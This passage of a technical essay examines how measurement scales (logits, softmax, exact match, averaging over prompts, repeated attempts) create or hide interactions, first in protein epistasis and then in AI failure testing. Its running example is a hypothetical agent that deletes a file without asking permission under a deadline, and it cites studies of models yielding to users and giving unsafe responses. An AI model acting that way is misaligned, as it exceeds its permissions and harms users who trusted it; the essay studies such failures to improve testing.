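Dupic and colleagues, who had produced several of the data sets, replied to an early version of the paper. They first rejected the criticism of reference sequences. Noise builds up if an analyst calculates each interaction by subtracting a few individual measurements, but most of the original studies had fitted all the coefficients together by least squares. For sites with two options, that gives exactly the same predictions as the averaged method at every order, whatever the noise or missing data.

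They are right about the predictions, but the coefficients need careful interpretation. In their final paper, Park and colleagues fit only single effects to the pattern 0, 0, 0, 1. Measured from the first cell, the true single effects are zero, but least squares estimates each as 0.5 and attributes 67% of the variance to them. Dupic and colleagues accept that least squares often gives biased reference-based coefficients, but argue that those coefficients are still the relevant ones when a protein evolves from a known starting point.

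Their second objection was that explained variance is a poor measure of importance. In their simulations, three-way terms had the same total size as single and pairwise terms but barely improved the fit. Similarly, the three-way term accounts for only 14% of the variance in a three-way conjunction. *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories* (Sailer and Harms, 2017), another study of five-mutation data sets, found that three-way interactions explained 1.2% of the variation in fitness in one set of *E. coli* mutations. Including them nevertheless shifted 34% of the probability from some evolutionary paths to others.

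Enzyme data also suggest that context matters more than the variance shares imply. *Pervasive epistasis exposes intramolecular networks in adaptive enzyme evolution* examined 395 pairs of mutations and found that in 95% of them, the interaction within the pair varied significantly with the other mutations present. This percentage is not directly comparable with the results of Park and colleagues, because an interaction can vary significantly without explaining much variance.

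#### Can a fitted curve hide a conjunction?

The third objection is that real interactions can produce a curve even when the measurement scale is linear. Dupic and colleagues simulated 12 mutations with additive effects and four pairwise interactions, measured on a linear scale. When they plotted the results against additive predictions, the points followed a curve. An analyst could easily have mistaken it for a limit of the measurement, and correcting for it would have hidden the interactions. Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues (2023), in *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes*, give a simpler case, in which a single interaction between two of six mutations makes one mutation's effect appear to depend on overall fitness.

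Park and colleagues tested for this problem by simulating proteins with only three-way effects and a logistic curve. Models with single and pairwise effects correctly explained none of the variation. But the simulation resembles parity, where the averages over single conditions and pairs contain no trace of the three-way effect. A conjunction does leave traces in those averages, and a model of single effects with a steep curve can fit them almost perfectly, which makes the conjunction harder to detect.

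The two groups interpret another antibody data set, CR9114-H3, in opposite ways. Most of its 65,536 variants, formed from two options at each of 16 sites, show no detectable binding to an influenza protein. Park and colleagues find almost no interactions between particular sites. They also report that a variant needs the favourable option at all three of the most important sites to bind measurably.

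These findings are compatible for the same reason that the three-condition agent has no interaction in log-odds. In their model, switching one of the three sites to its favourable option adds between 4.2 and 5.2 to the log-odds of binding. With all three favourable and the other sites at their average, the antibody is bound 36% of the time. With only two favourable, the model implies that it is bound about 0.5% of the time.

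Dupic and colleagues regard such mutations as essential for binding, and excluded them when calculating interactions in their original analysis. In their view, proteins often bind only when several contacts form together. If so, a model that gives each mutation a strong separate effect has to include made-up binding strengths so weak that they fall below the detection limit. They also argue that binding strength should be measured in free energy. Biochemists already have theoretical reasons to expect additive effects on that scale, so they say a further curve needs its own justification. Park and colleagues reply that laboratory methods for measuring free energy have limits too.

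Both accounts predict no detectable binding unless all three sites are favourable, so the logistic model's success in predicting new variants does not favour either one. Their predictions differ below the detection limit. If the effects are additive, binding should be far stronger with two favourable sites than with one, and far stronger with one than with none. Under a strict conjunction, binding would be equally weak in all three cases. A more sensitive measurement could in principle test this, but Dupic and colleagues say that any binding below their experiment's range is non-specific, which would leave nothing meaningful to measure there.

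## Token log-probabilities and answer margins

An agent that deletes no files in 200 runs may have come close to deleting one in every run or in none, and counting failures cannot distinguish these cases. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one, so a tester who can read those probabilities can see a failure becoming more likely before any run fails.

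### From logits to a pass or fail

These probabilities come partway through a chain of steps, and each step can turn additive effects into an interaction:

1. The model's layers add to a running list of numbers, and a final linear step turns that list into one score for each token, called a logit. Most models first rescale the list to a standard size, which is a nonlinear operation. The layers are nonlinear too, so two conditions in a prompt need not have additive effects on the logits.
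2. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities: P(i) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. Because of the exponential and the shared total, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, as Heimersheim and Nanda note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024).
3. Decoding picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest logit, which is a step function. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after dividing the logits by a setting called the temperature.
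4. The model repeats these steps for every token, so the probability of a whole answer is a product.
5. The grader reduces the finished text to a pass or a fail. If the grade depends on a continuous score passing a threshold, smooth progress can look like a cliff, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

Suppose the file-deletion agent is about to write either "ask" or "delete", and every other token has negligible probability. Its margin is the logit of "ask" minus the logit of "delete". With only two answers, the softmax reduces to the logistic function, so the margin is the log-odds of passing. In the table, the deadline (A) and the log file (B) each lower the margin by 2.

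| Measure | Both off | A only, or B only | Both on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "ask" | −0.05 | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.74 |
| Log-probability of "delete" | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Failure rate, sampling at temperature 1 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | +24 points |
| Failure rate, greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100 points |

Each condition alone reduces the agent's answer margin by two thirds of the amount needed to make it fail. With greedy decoding, a tester who sees only the outputs would miss this and report that the agent fails only when both conditions are present.

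Temperature controls how sharply the failure rate changes with the margin. At a temperature of 0.25, the failure rate is 1.8% with either condition alone and 98.2% with both, so the interaction grows from 24 to 95 percentage points. The effects still add in log-odds, because lowering the temperature multiplies every margin by the same number.

### Where log-probabilities flatten

The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all tokens' exponentiated logits: ln P(i) = z_i − ln Σ e^(z_j). If the token's logit rises while the others stay fixed, its log-probability rises at the rate 1 − P(i). The log-probability therefore rises almost as fast as the logit when the token is unlikely, but barely rises when the token is already almost certain.

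| Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in the token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | +3.91 | +4.60 |
| 50% to 99% | +0.68 | +4.60 |
| 99% to 99.9999% | +0.01 | +9.22 |

The last row comes from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), which studies how a model suppresses an answer that its instructions forbid. If a safe answer is already very likely, two conditions that each made failure much rarer would barely change the safe answer's log-probability. So when failures are rare, it is better to record the log-probability of the failing answer. For example, if a deadline raises the probability of the failing answer "delete" from 0.01% to 1%, the log-probability of "delete" changes by 4.6 and that of the safe answer "ask" by only 0.01.

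Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the normalizing term they share and leaves the difference between their logits. A tester who has only log-probabilities can therefore still calculate a margin, which does not flatten at either end.

With more than two candidates, the tester has to choose which competitor to measure the margin against. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 5 and two wrong answers, X and Y, each have a logit of 0. Condition A adds 3 to X's logit and condition B adds 3 to Y's. The margin over the best competitor is 5 with neither condition and 2 with A, B or both. This is an interaction of +3 even though the logits are additive, because the best competitor's logit is a maximum, and a maximum is nonlinear. The margin over X alone has no interaction. The log-odds of the correct answer against all the others have an interaction of +1.7, so with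 several competitors they no longer equal either margin.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answer options. As models grow, probability moves among the wrong options as well as towards the right one, and the score depends on both movements.

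Most answers take more than one token. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on the answer's earlier tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. An answer of two tokens at −0.5 each totals −1.0, and one of five tokens at −0.3 each totals −1.5. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher average per token. Switching between totals and averages can therefore reverse the sign of the margin between two answers.

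### Exact match as a product

If a model samples at temperature 1, the probability that it writes a particular answer is the exponential of the sum of that answer's token log-probabilities. If every token has the same probability p of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the model gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L.

| Probability per token | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
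|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 16.8% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% |

In the last column, steady progress on single tokens looks like a long failure followed by sudden success. The same curve can make two aids seem to work only in combination. Suppose a worked example and a hint each raise the probability of a correct token from 80% to 88%, and both raise it to 96%. On a 20-token answer, the model passes 1.2% of the time with neither, 7.8% with either one and 44.2% with both. The interaction in the pass rate is +30 percentage points, even though the effects on the per-token probability add exactly.

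The distortion reverses for harmful conditions. If each condition lowers the probability per token from 99% to 97%, and the two together lower it to 95%, the failure rates are 18.2%, 45.6%, 45.6% and 64.2%, an interaction of −9 percentage points. The log success rate is the natural scale because the logarithm of p^L is L times the log-probability of one token. Effects that add in the log-probability of one token therefore also add in the log success rate, whatever the answer length.

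### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument that a choice of metric created a pattern in AI results uses this product rule. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, with test scores that stay near chance and then jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came mostly from how the tests were scored. If the probability of a correct token rises smoothly with model size, exact match will still rise abruptly on long answers. They acknowledged that their formula assumes errors on different tokens are independent, which is not really true.

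They tested the idea in several ways:

- They rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size, but token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, improved smoothly.
- They generated more test problems. Small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic turned out to score above chance.
- They reviewed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had labelled there used one of two metrics, exact string match or a multiple-choice grade.
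- They rescored the LaMDA models' multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities instead of only the top choice, and the jumps disappeared.

The rescoring is stronger evidence than the 92% figure because it changes the metric while keeping the model's outputs fixed. The 92% would mean little if most of the tests used those two metrics. But a smooth metric can also hide differences in difficulty or skill. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance barely separated easy from hard word-unscrambling questions and was only weakly related to exact match. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, doubts that token edit distance measures arithmetic skill. If each digit is a token, answering 4999 when the sum is 5000 counts as four errors, while answering 9000 counts as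 one.

The 2022 paper had already found jumps on three tasks under every partial-credit metric it tried. Those jumps could still come from the metrics, because partial credit does not guarantee a linear scale. Schaeffer and his co-authors classify a version of ROUGE, one of those metrics, as nonlinear or discontinuous.

#### Jumps that survive a change of metric

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their test scores with pretraining loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the next token in the training text. On eight of 12 datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which cover school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

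For the two exam datasets, MMLU and C-Eval, the turning point stayed in the same place when performance was measured by the probability of the correct choice or by the Brier score. The Brier score improved a little earlier, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options 25%. A model can approach that score just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

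The flat stretch is better evidence than the climb that follows, because a change of scale can make a small rise look steep, but no strictly increasing scale can completely flatten a real rise. Compression is also unlikely to explain the flat stretch, since a change in the average margin would be easy to see at a probability of 25%, which is far from either end of the softmax curve.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. Probability is continuous but nonlinear in the answer margin, so a steady climb in the margin from −4 to +4 raises the probability from 2% to 98%, with most of the rise in the middle. The experiments it cites on algorithmic tasks are more persuasive. In these, the loss stayed flat until the model learned which earlier tokens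 to attend to. Intervening on that attention pattern could make the loss drop earlier, which suggests a real change inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

#### When the smooth measure moves first

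*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tracked both accuracy and log-probability during training. The models were small, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, and learned eight tasks, including sorting, parity and multiplication. Accuracy took 3 to 15 times as long to reach 50% as log-probability took to reach the midpoint between its initial and final values. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%.

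Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this gap. The models chose among 41 characters, so an untrained one gives each character a probability of about 1/41, or a log-probability of −3.71. If training brings the correct character's log-probability close to zero, the midpoint is −1.86, or a probability of 16%. At that midpoint, a three-character answer would be entirely right only about 0.4% of the time, even though log-probability is halfway to its final value.

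Billa therefore counts an ability as starting when accuracy passes 50%. How far log-probability leads accuracy also depends on the threshold. When log-probability had covered three quarters of its range, accuracy was already between 30% and 65%. In failure testing, this means a condition can change log-probability a great deal without producing any failures, and another change of the same size may then produce many.

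Billa also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct token from the models' internal activations. Just before an 85-million-parameter model learned to reverse five digits, it got no answers right, but a probe identified 77% of tokens. The product rule again explains part of that difference, since 77% accuracy per token gives only a 27% chance of getting five independent digits all right. The rest suggests that the activations held information the model was not yet using.

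### Measuring effects inside a model

Researchers who intervene inside a model face the same choice of scale. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. They then run it on an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component probably helps recall the location.

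Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared ways of measuring how activation patching changes a model's output. One test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved, including two that lower the correct name's logit. When Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt by swapping names, they detected both of these heads using the logit difference between the names, but only one using the probability of the correct name. This can happen because probability can't fall below zero, so a head that lowers an already tiny probability hardly changes it.

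*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) makes the same point about multiple-choice questions. After the softmax, an option that a component suppressed can look the same as one it did not affect, since both have probabilities near zero. The study still reports probabilities alongside logits, because probabilities show how an answer ranks against the whole vocabulary and are easier to compare across models.

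Counting changed answers loses even more information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on the name task, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other one. Suppose patching either of two components lowers that difference by 2.1. Either patch alone leaves it at 1.4, so the answer stays the same, but both together bring it to −0.7, so the answer flips. A researcher counting flips would conclude that only the combination matters, even though the two effects on the logit difference add exactly.

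When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each component adds its output to the model's running total, so it can easily shift a logit difference by a fixed amount, but it can't easily do the same to a probability. They also warn that a patch can improve the logit difference just by damaging the model, because the model favours the wrong answer on the altered prompt and anything that pushes it towards random guessing counts as an improvement. Checking each answer's log-probability separately can expose this.

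Some interactions come from a real dependence between components, and converting probabilities to logits does not remove them. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables the main head and then replace about 70% of its contribution. If the main head adds 3 to the logit difference and the backup is idle, disabling the main head alone lowers the difference by 0.9, disabling the backup alone does not change it, and disabling both lowers it by 3. The joint reduction is 2.1 larger than the sum of the separate reductions.

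#### How much single features explain

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often such dependences matter. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, Ma et al. took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed hundreds of random subsets. They fitted a model that gives each feature a fixed effect and tested its predictions on subsets left out of the fit.

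Across three language models and six behaviours, the summed effects of single features left between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variation in the output unexplained. An output that depended only on a conjunction of two features would leave 33% unexplained, and one that depended only on a conjunction of three would leave 57%. So these outputs did not depend mainly on conjunctions, though a small conjunction could exist alongside larger separate effects. Adding pairs of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

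These figures depend on the output scale. Ma and colleagues measured a logit difference for five behaviours and the raw logit of the correct answer for the sixth, factual recall. Both measures come before the softmax and the choice of a top answer, so the result does not show that single features would explain probabilities or failure rates equally well. The figures also depend on the layer. At the earliest layers examined in the three main models, the unexplained share was between 11% and 32%, perhaps because more nonlinear computation remained.

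In one further experiment, Ma and colleagues added 16 steering directions to a Llama model in different combinations and measured its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. Picking the top answer is a step function, which may account for some of the increase in unexplained variation. But the experiment also added new directions at 16 layers instead of removing existing features at one, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the scale.

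### What token probabilities leave out

Many closed models return only text. The 2023 study of emergent abilities could query the GPT family but had to rely on published results for other model families. Without token probabilities, a tester can estimate log-odds only from repeated runs, which works poorly when failures are rare.

A tester who has the probabilities must also decide which text counts as the failure. An agent can delete a file with several different commands, and the chance of failure is the sum of their probabilities. If a deadline lowers one command's probability from 4% to 1% and raises another's from 1% to 6%, the log-probability of the first falls by 1.39 while the total rises from 5% to 7%. The tester needs the probability that any of the commands occurs, which adding their log-probabilities does not give.

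Visible reasoning causes a different problem, because the probability of the final token is conditional on the reasoning the model wrote before it. Suppose an agent concludes in 90% of runs that it should ask for permission, and then deletes the file in 0.01% of those runs. In the other 10%, it concludes that it should delete the file, and does so 99.9% of the time. The overall failure rate is 10%, but the margin at the last step is about +9 in most runs and −7 in the rest. A deadline could triple the failure rate to 30% by making the agent conclude more often that it should delete the file, without changing either margin. To detect that effect, the tester has to sample the reasoning many times and average the resulting probabilities of failure.

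## Averages over prompts and repeated attempts

Sampling an agent's reasoning many times gives an average failure rate for one prompt. Most tests also average over a set of prompts, some of which cause failures far more often than others. As *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes, one run of one prompt can only give a rate of 0 or 1, so a rate in between must be an average. Averaging changes how the failure rate depends on the conditions, and it can create an interaction that none of the individual prompts has.

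### Two types of prompt

Suppose half the prompts in the file-deletion test are resistant, with baseline log-odds of failure of −6, and the other half are risky, with a baseline of 0. The deadline (A) and the log file (B) each add 2 to the log-odds for both types of prompt.

| | Resistant prompts | Risky prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0.2% | 50.0% | 25.1% |
| A only, or B only | 1.8% | 88.1% | 44.9% |
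| Both | 11.9% | 98.2% | 55.1% |
| Interaction in log-odds | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Interaction in rates | +8.6 points | −28.0 points | −9.7 points |

Within each type of prompt, either condition multiplies the odds of failure by 7.4, whether or not the other is present. When the two types are averaged, it multiplies the odds by 2.4 without the other condition and by 1.5 with it. The first condition raises the failure rate on risky prompts from 50% to 88%, so the second can't raise it much further. The failure rate on resistant prompts is still so low that the second condition raises it too little to make up the difference.

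If s is the sum of the conditions' effects, the averaged rate is ½σ(s − 6) + ½σ(s). This curve rises, flattens near 50% and rises again, so it is not logistic. The effects would add on the scale given by the curve's inverse, so the interaction is removable, but a tester can't construct that scale without knowing the mix of prompts.

The mix also determines the interaction's sign. If only 1% of the prompts are risky, the averaged rates are 0.7%, 2.7%, 2.7% and 12.8%, and the interaction in log-odds is +0.39. Two teams could therefore test the same model on the same two types of prompt, in different proportions, and report opposite interactions. With the even mix and a new prompt drawn for every run, a test for an interaction in log-odds would find a significant one about 45% of the time with 250 runs per cell and 95% of the time with 1,000.

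### Non-collapsibility

An effect measure is collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2019) gives a drug trial example in which the odds ratio (the factor by which treatment multiplies the odds) is not collapsible. The drug raises the risk of a side effect from 50% to 75% in men and from 25% to 50% in women, so the odds ratio is 3 in both groups. In a population that is a quarter men, the overall risk rises from 31.25% to 56.25%, an odds ratio of 2.83. The risk difference is 25 percentage points in men, in women and overall. The discrepancy in the odds ratio is a property of the measure and not a bias in the sample, so randomisation doesn't remove it.

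Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain why averaging over subgroups can change the odds ratio, using the function that converts each subgroup's rate without a condition into its rate with the condition. If the condition adds a fixed number of points or multiplies the rate by a fixed factor, this function is a straight line, so applying it before or after averaging gives the same result. An odds ratio of 10 gives the function 10p/(1 + 9p), which is curved. Applying it to the average rate therefore gives a different result from applying it to each subgroup's rate and then averaging, and the overall odds ratio moves towards 1. In their example, baseline log-odds are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the odds ratio is 10 at every baseline value but about 1.6 overall.

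Any link that keeps rates between 0% and 100% has to curve like this, so probit and complementary log-log effects are not collapsible either. Effects on the log success rate are collapsible, because a condition that multiplies every prompt's pass rate by the same factor also multiplies the average pass rate by that factor.

#### From a smaller effect to a false interaction

Shrinking a condition's effect creates an interaction only if the effect shrinks by different amounts with the other condition on and off. Su and Lee (2016), in *False Appearance of Gene–Environment Interactions in Genetic Association Studies*, simulated diseases that depended on a gene, an exposure and an unmeasured third factor, with effects that added in log-odds. When the analysis left out the third factor, up to about 40% of studies with 5,000 people found a significant interaction between gene and exposure. Including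 the factor reduced this to about 5%. In a test of an AI model, the type of prompt can act as the unmeasured factor.

Su and Lee recommend collapsible measures such as the risk ratio. With these measures, averaging doesn't create an interaction when every subgroup has the same risk ratios, but it doesn't remove an existing one on the chosen scale either. In the two-type example, both types have a negative interaction in log failure rate (−0.09 and −0.46), and so does the average (−0.38).

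Averaging over prompts can also create an interaction on the risk-ratio (log failure rate) scale when the conditions affect prompts differently. Suppose that on half the prompts, each of two conditions multiplies the failure rate by 10, from 0.1% with neither condition to 1% with one and 10% with both. On the other half, the conditions have no effect and the rate stays at 0.1%. Neither half has an interaction on this scale. But the average failure rate is 0.1% with neither condition, 0.55% with either one alone and 5.05% with both, while multiplying the separate effects would predict 3.0% with both.

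Rate differences don't have this problem, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. Plečko (2024) writes this out for populations of individual units in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*. The interaction in rates is a difference of differences, so it averages the same way, and the −9.7 points in the table are midway between +8.6 and −28.0. This average is correct, but it doesn't show that the conditions reinforce each other on one type of prompt and not on the other.

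Averaging log-odds instead of rates also avoids the problem. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) shows that the odds ratio is collapsible under this kind of averaging. In the two-type example, the average log-odds are −3, −1, −1 and +1, with no interaction. But the baseline average of −3 corresponds to a failure rate of 4.7%, while the agent fails in 25.1% of baseline runs. Prompts with no observed failures also need one of the corrections for empty cells.

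#### The shape of the spread

*Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that non-collapsibility has a large effect only when the condition's effect is strong and the subgroups differ greatly in risk. Whether non-collapsibility produces an interaction depends on how the prompts are distributed. The log-odds of the two prompt types have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 3. If the prompts' log-odds instead followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the averaged rates would be 19.4%, 38.7%, 38.7% and 61.3%, and the interaction in log-odds would be only −0.04.

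When prompt difficulty is normally distributed, averaging mostly shrinks the effects. An approximation in *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* divides each effect by √(1 + 0.346τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of difficulty. Here, that reduces an effect of 2 to about 0.99. If difficulty instead follows the bridge distribution, which has slightly heavier tails, the averaged rates still follow a logistic model exactly, with every coefficient multiplied by the same number, as *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data* (2011) explains. Averaging then creates no interaction. Interactions created by averaging are mainly a concern when prompts fall into separate clumps.

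#### Reversals that no prompt shows

Averaging over prompts can produce a non-removable interaction if a condition raises failures on some prompts and lowers them on others. Suppose condition A adds 2 to the log-odds of failure on risky prompts and subtracts 2 on resistant ones, and condition B adds 6 on both. The effects of A and B add exactly on the log-odds scale within each type of prompt.

| Conditions on | Resistant prompts | Risky prompts | Average |
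|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2% | 50.0% | 25.1% |
| A only | 0.03% | 88.1% | 44.1% |
| B only | 50.0% | 99.8% | 74.9% |
| Both | 11.9% | 99.97% | 55.9% |

On average, A raises the failure rate by 19 percentage points without B and lowers it by 19 points with B, but B doesn't reverse A's effect on any single prompt. B only changes how much A can move the failure rate on each prompt. A tester who finds a reversal in averaged rates therefore has to look at the prompts separately before concluding that B changes how the model responds to A.

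### At least one failure in n attempts

Some tests run each prompt several times and count it as failed if any attempt fails. For a prompt with failure rate p and n independent attempts, the new rate is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is another change of scale. With 20 attempts, the original file-deletion rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 21.5% become 18%, 64%, 64% and 99%.

| Interaction in | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
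|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | +12.5 points | +29.8 points | −10.9 points |
| Log failure rate | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.82 |
| Log success rate | −0.15 | −0.75 | −2.99 |
| Log-odds | 0.00 | +0.35 | +2.17 |
| Complementary log-log | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

In percentage points, the interaction more than doubles with five attempts. With 20 it turns negative, because either condition alone makes most prompts fail at least once. In log-odds, an interaction appears where there was none. The log success rate is multiplied by the number of attempts, n, just as it is multiplied by the number of tokens in an answer. On the complementary log-log scale, extra attempts add ln n to every cell, which leaves the interaction unchanged.

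Other tests apply the same rule across different conditions. M³-Test, for instance, counts the questions that a model fails under at least one of 400 combinations. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each combination would fail 98% of questions.

#### Prompts that rarely fail

The formula holds for a single prompt, but applying it to a failure rate averaged across prompts can give very inaccurate results. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on the model Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe responses was 7.5% both with five runs per prompt and with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 (14%) to 1,554 (27%). If every prompt had a failure rate of 7.5%, about 32% would have failed at least once in five runs, and practically all would have in 150.

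Some of the newly found failures may be grading errors. The automatic judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, and each repeated run gives it another chance to flag a safe response by mistake. Over 150 runs, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses would flag at least one response for 14% of the prompts that produce only safe responses.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied how the average changes as attempts increase, using the Pythia language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance of no success in k attempts falls exponentially with k. Averaged over problems, it falls much more slowly, roughly as k^−b, because a few problems have tiny success rates and remain unsolved after many attempts. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1,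 the average chance of no success in k attempts is 1/(k + 1). After 20 attempts that is 4.8%, compared with about one in a million if every problem had a success rate of 50%.

The same mathematics applies to failures, and averaging over prompts changes the scale on which effects add. If each condition doubles the rate of slips on every prompt, the effects for a single prompt add on the complementary log-log scale. In the average, doubling the rate of slips is equivalent to doubling the number of attempts. Under this power law, each condition therefore multiplies the share of prompts without a failure by 2^−b, so the effects add in the log success rate.

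*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes estimating the underlying rates with Bayesian intervals instead of scoring whether any of k attempts succeeds. In its experiments on mathematics tests, this method ranked models more consistently with fewer samples. A tester who has an estimated rate for each prompt can also calculate the at-least-once rate for any number of attempts.

### Prompt-level models

A mixed-effects logistic model gives every prompt its own baseline:

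log-odds for prompt i = b + u_i + β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2

The term u_i is how much more or less failure-prone prompt i is than average. The tester usually assumes these terms follow a normal distribution and estimates its width. The coefficient β12 is the interaction in log-odds within a prompt, so its estimate would be near zero with enough repeated runs of the two-type example. To recover the −0.48 in the averages, the tester can calculate each prompt's predicted rate in every cell and average the rates within each cell. Daniel and colleagues describe this procedure for odds ratios in general.

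If each prompt is run once, in only one of the four cells, the data contain only four averaged rates, and fitting a statistical model cannot show whether an interaction arose within prompts or from averaging.

Several recent evaluations use such models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a separate baseline for each prompt when testing whether modality and search interact. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of AI models that yield to users on medical questions, includes one for each question and one for each AI model, on the grounds that ordinary logistic regression would understate the standard errors. Non-collapsibility is another reason to include these baselines, because regressions with and without them estimate different coefficients even with unlimited data.

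These statistical models can also separate variation in failure rates between questions from inconsistency on the same question, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) do in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, compares two reasoning tasks on which AI models averaged about 83%. The AI models were more consistent across repeated attempts on questions about tables than on questions about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. A condition with the same effect on every question could therefore change the two averages by different amounts.

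#### What the models assume

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute, which also ran the propensity study of 12 scenario features. Its models group results by task, domain and AI model, and pull uncertain estimates towards the group average. This makes estimates more stable when a test has fewer than 20 results per group, but it also gives the priors more influence. One example uses a prior under which domains differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds. The estimated success rates were 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. The thousands of responses in that example easily outweighed the prior, but ten runs per task might not.

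The usual normal distribution may also be wrong for agents. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that models mostly either passed a given task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1, predicted the data better than a binomial model. But the beta-binomial model applies the log-odds scale to the mean of that distribution, not to the individual rates. Its coefficients are therefore partly averaged effects, and some of the non-collapsibility returns.

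The simple mixed-effects model above also assumes that a condition has the same effect on every prompt. In the reversal example, where A helps on one type of prompt and hurts on the other, the model would need a separate effect of A for each prompt as well as a separate baseline, and estimating these effects takes many more runs.

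## The claim that failures need several conditions at once

A tester may find that a model passes with either of two conditions alone and fails with both. It is tempting to reason from there as follows:

1. Each condition alone produces no failures.
2. The two together do.
3. So neither condition contributes anything by itself.
4. So the failure needs the conjunction, with both conditions present.
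5. So no simpler test could have predicted it.

Steps 1 and 2 are observations, and Steps 3, 4 and 5 are inferences. Step 3 does not follow, because a condition can push a model towards failure without making it fail. A deadline and a log file might each cut the file-deletion agent's answer margin from +3 to +1. Step 5 does not follow either, because a tester who had recorded those margins would have predicted a margin of −1 with both conditions present. Step 4 is easier to defend, but only for one meaning of "needs".

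Step 1 is hard to establish when outputs are random, because a cell with no failures in 200 runs can still have a true failure rate of 1.5%. Two recent studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, mostly avoid this problem. Their models always pick the most probable next token, so the same input nearly always gets the same answer.

### Questions that pass every single-change test

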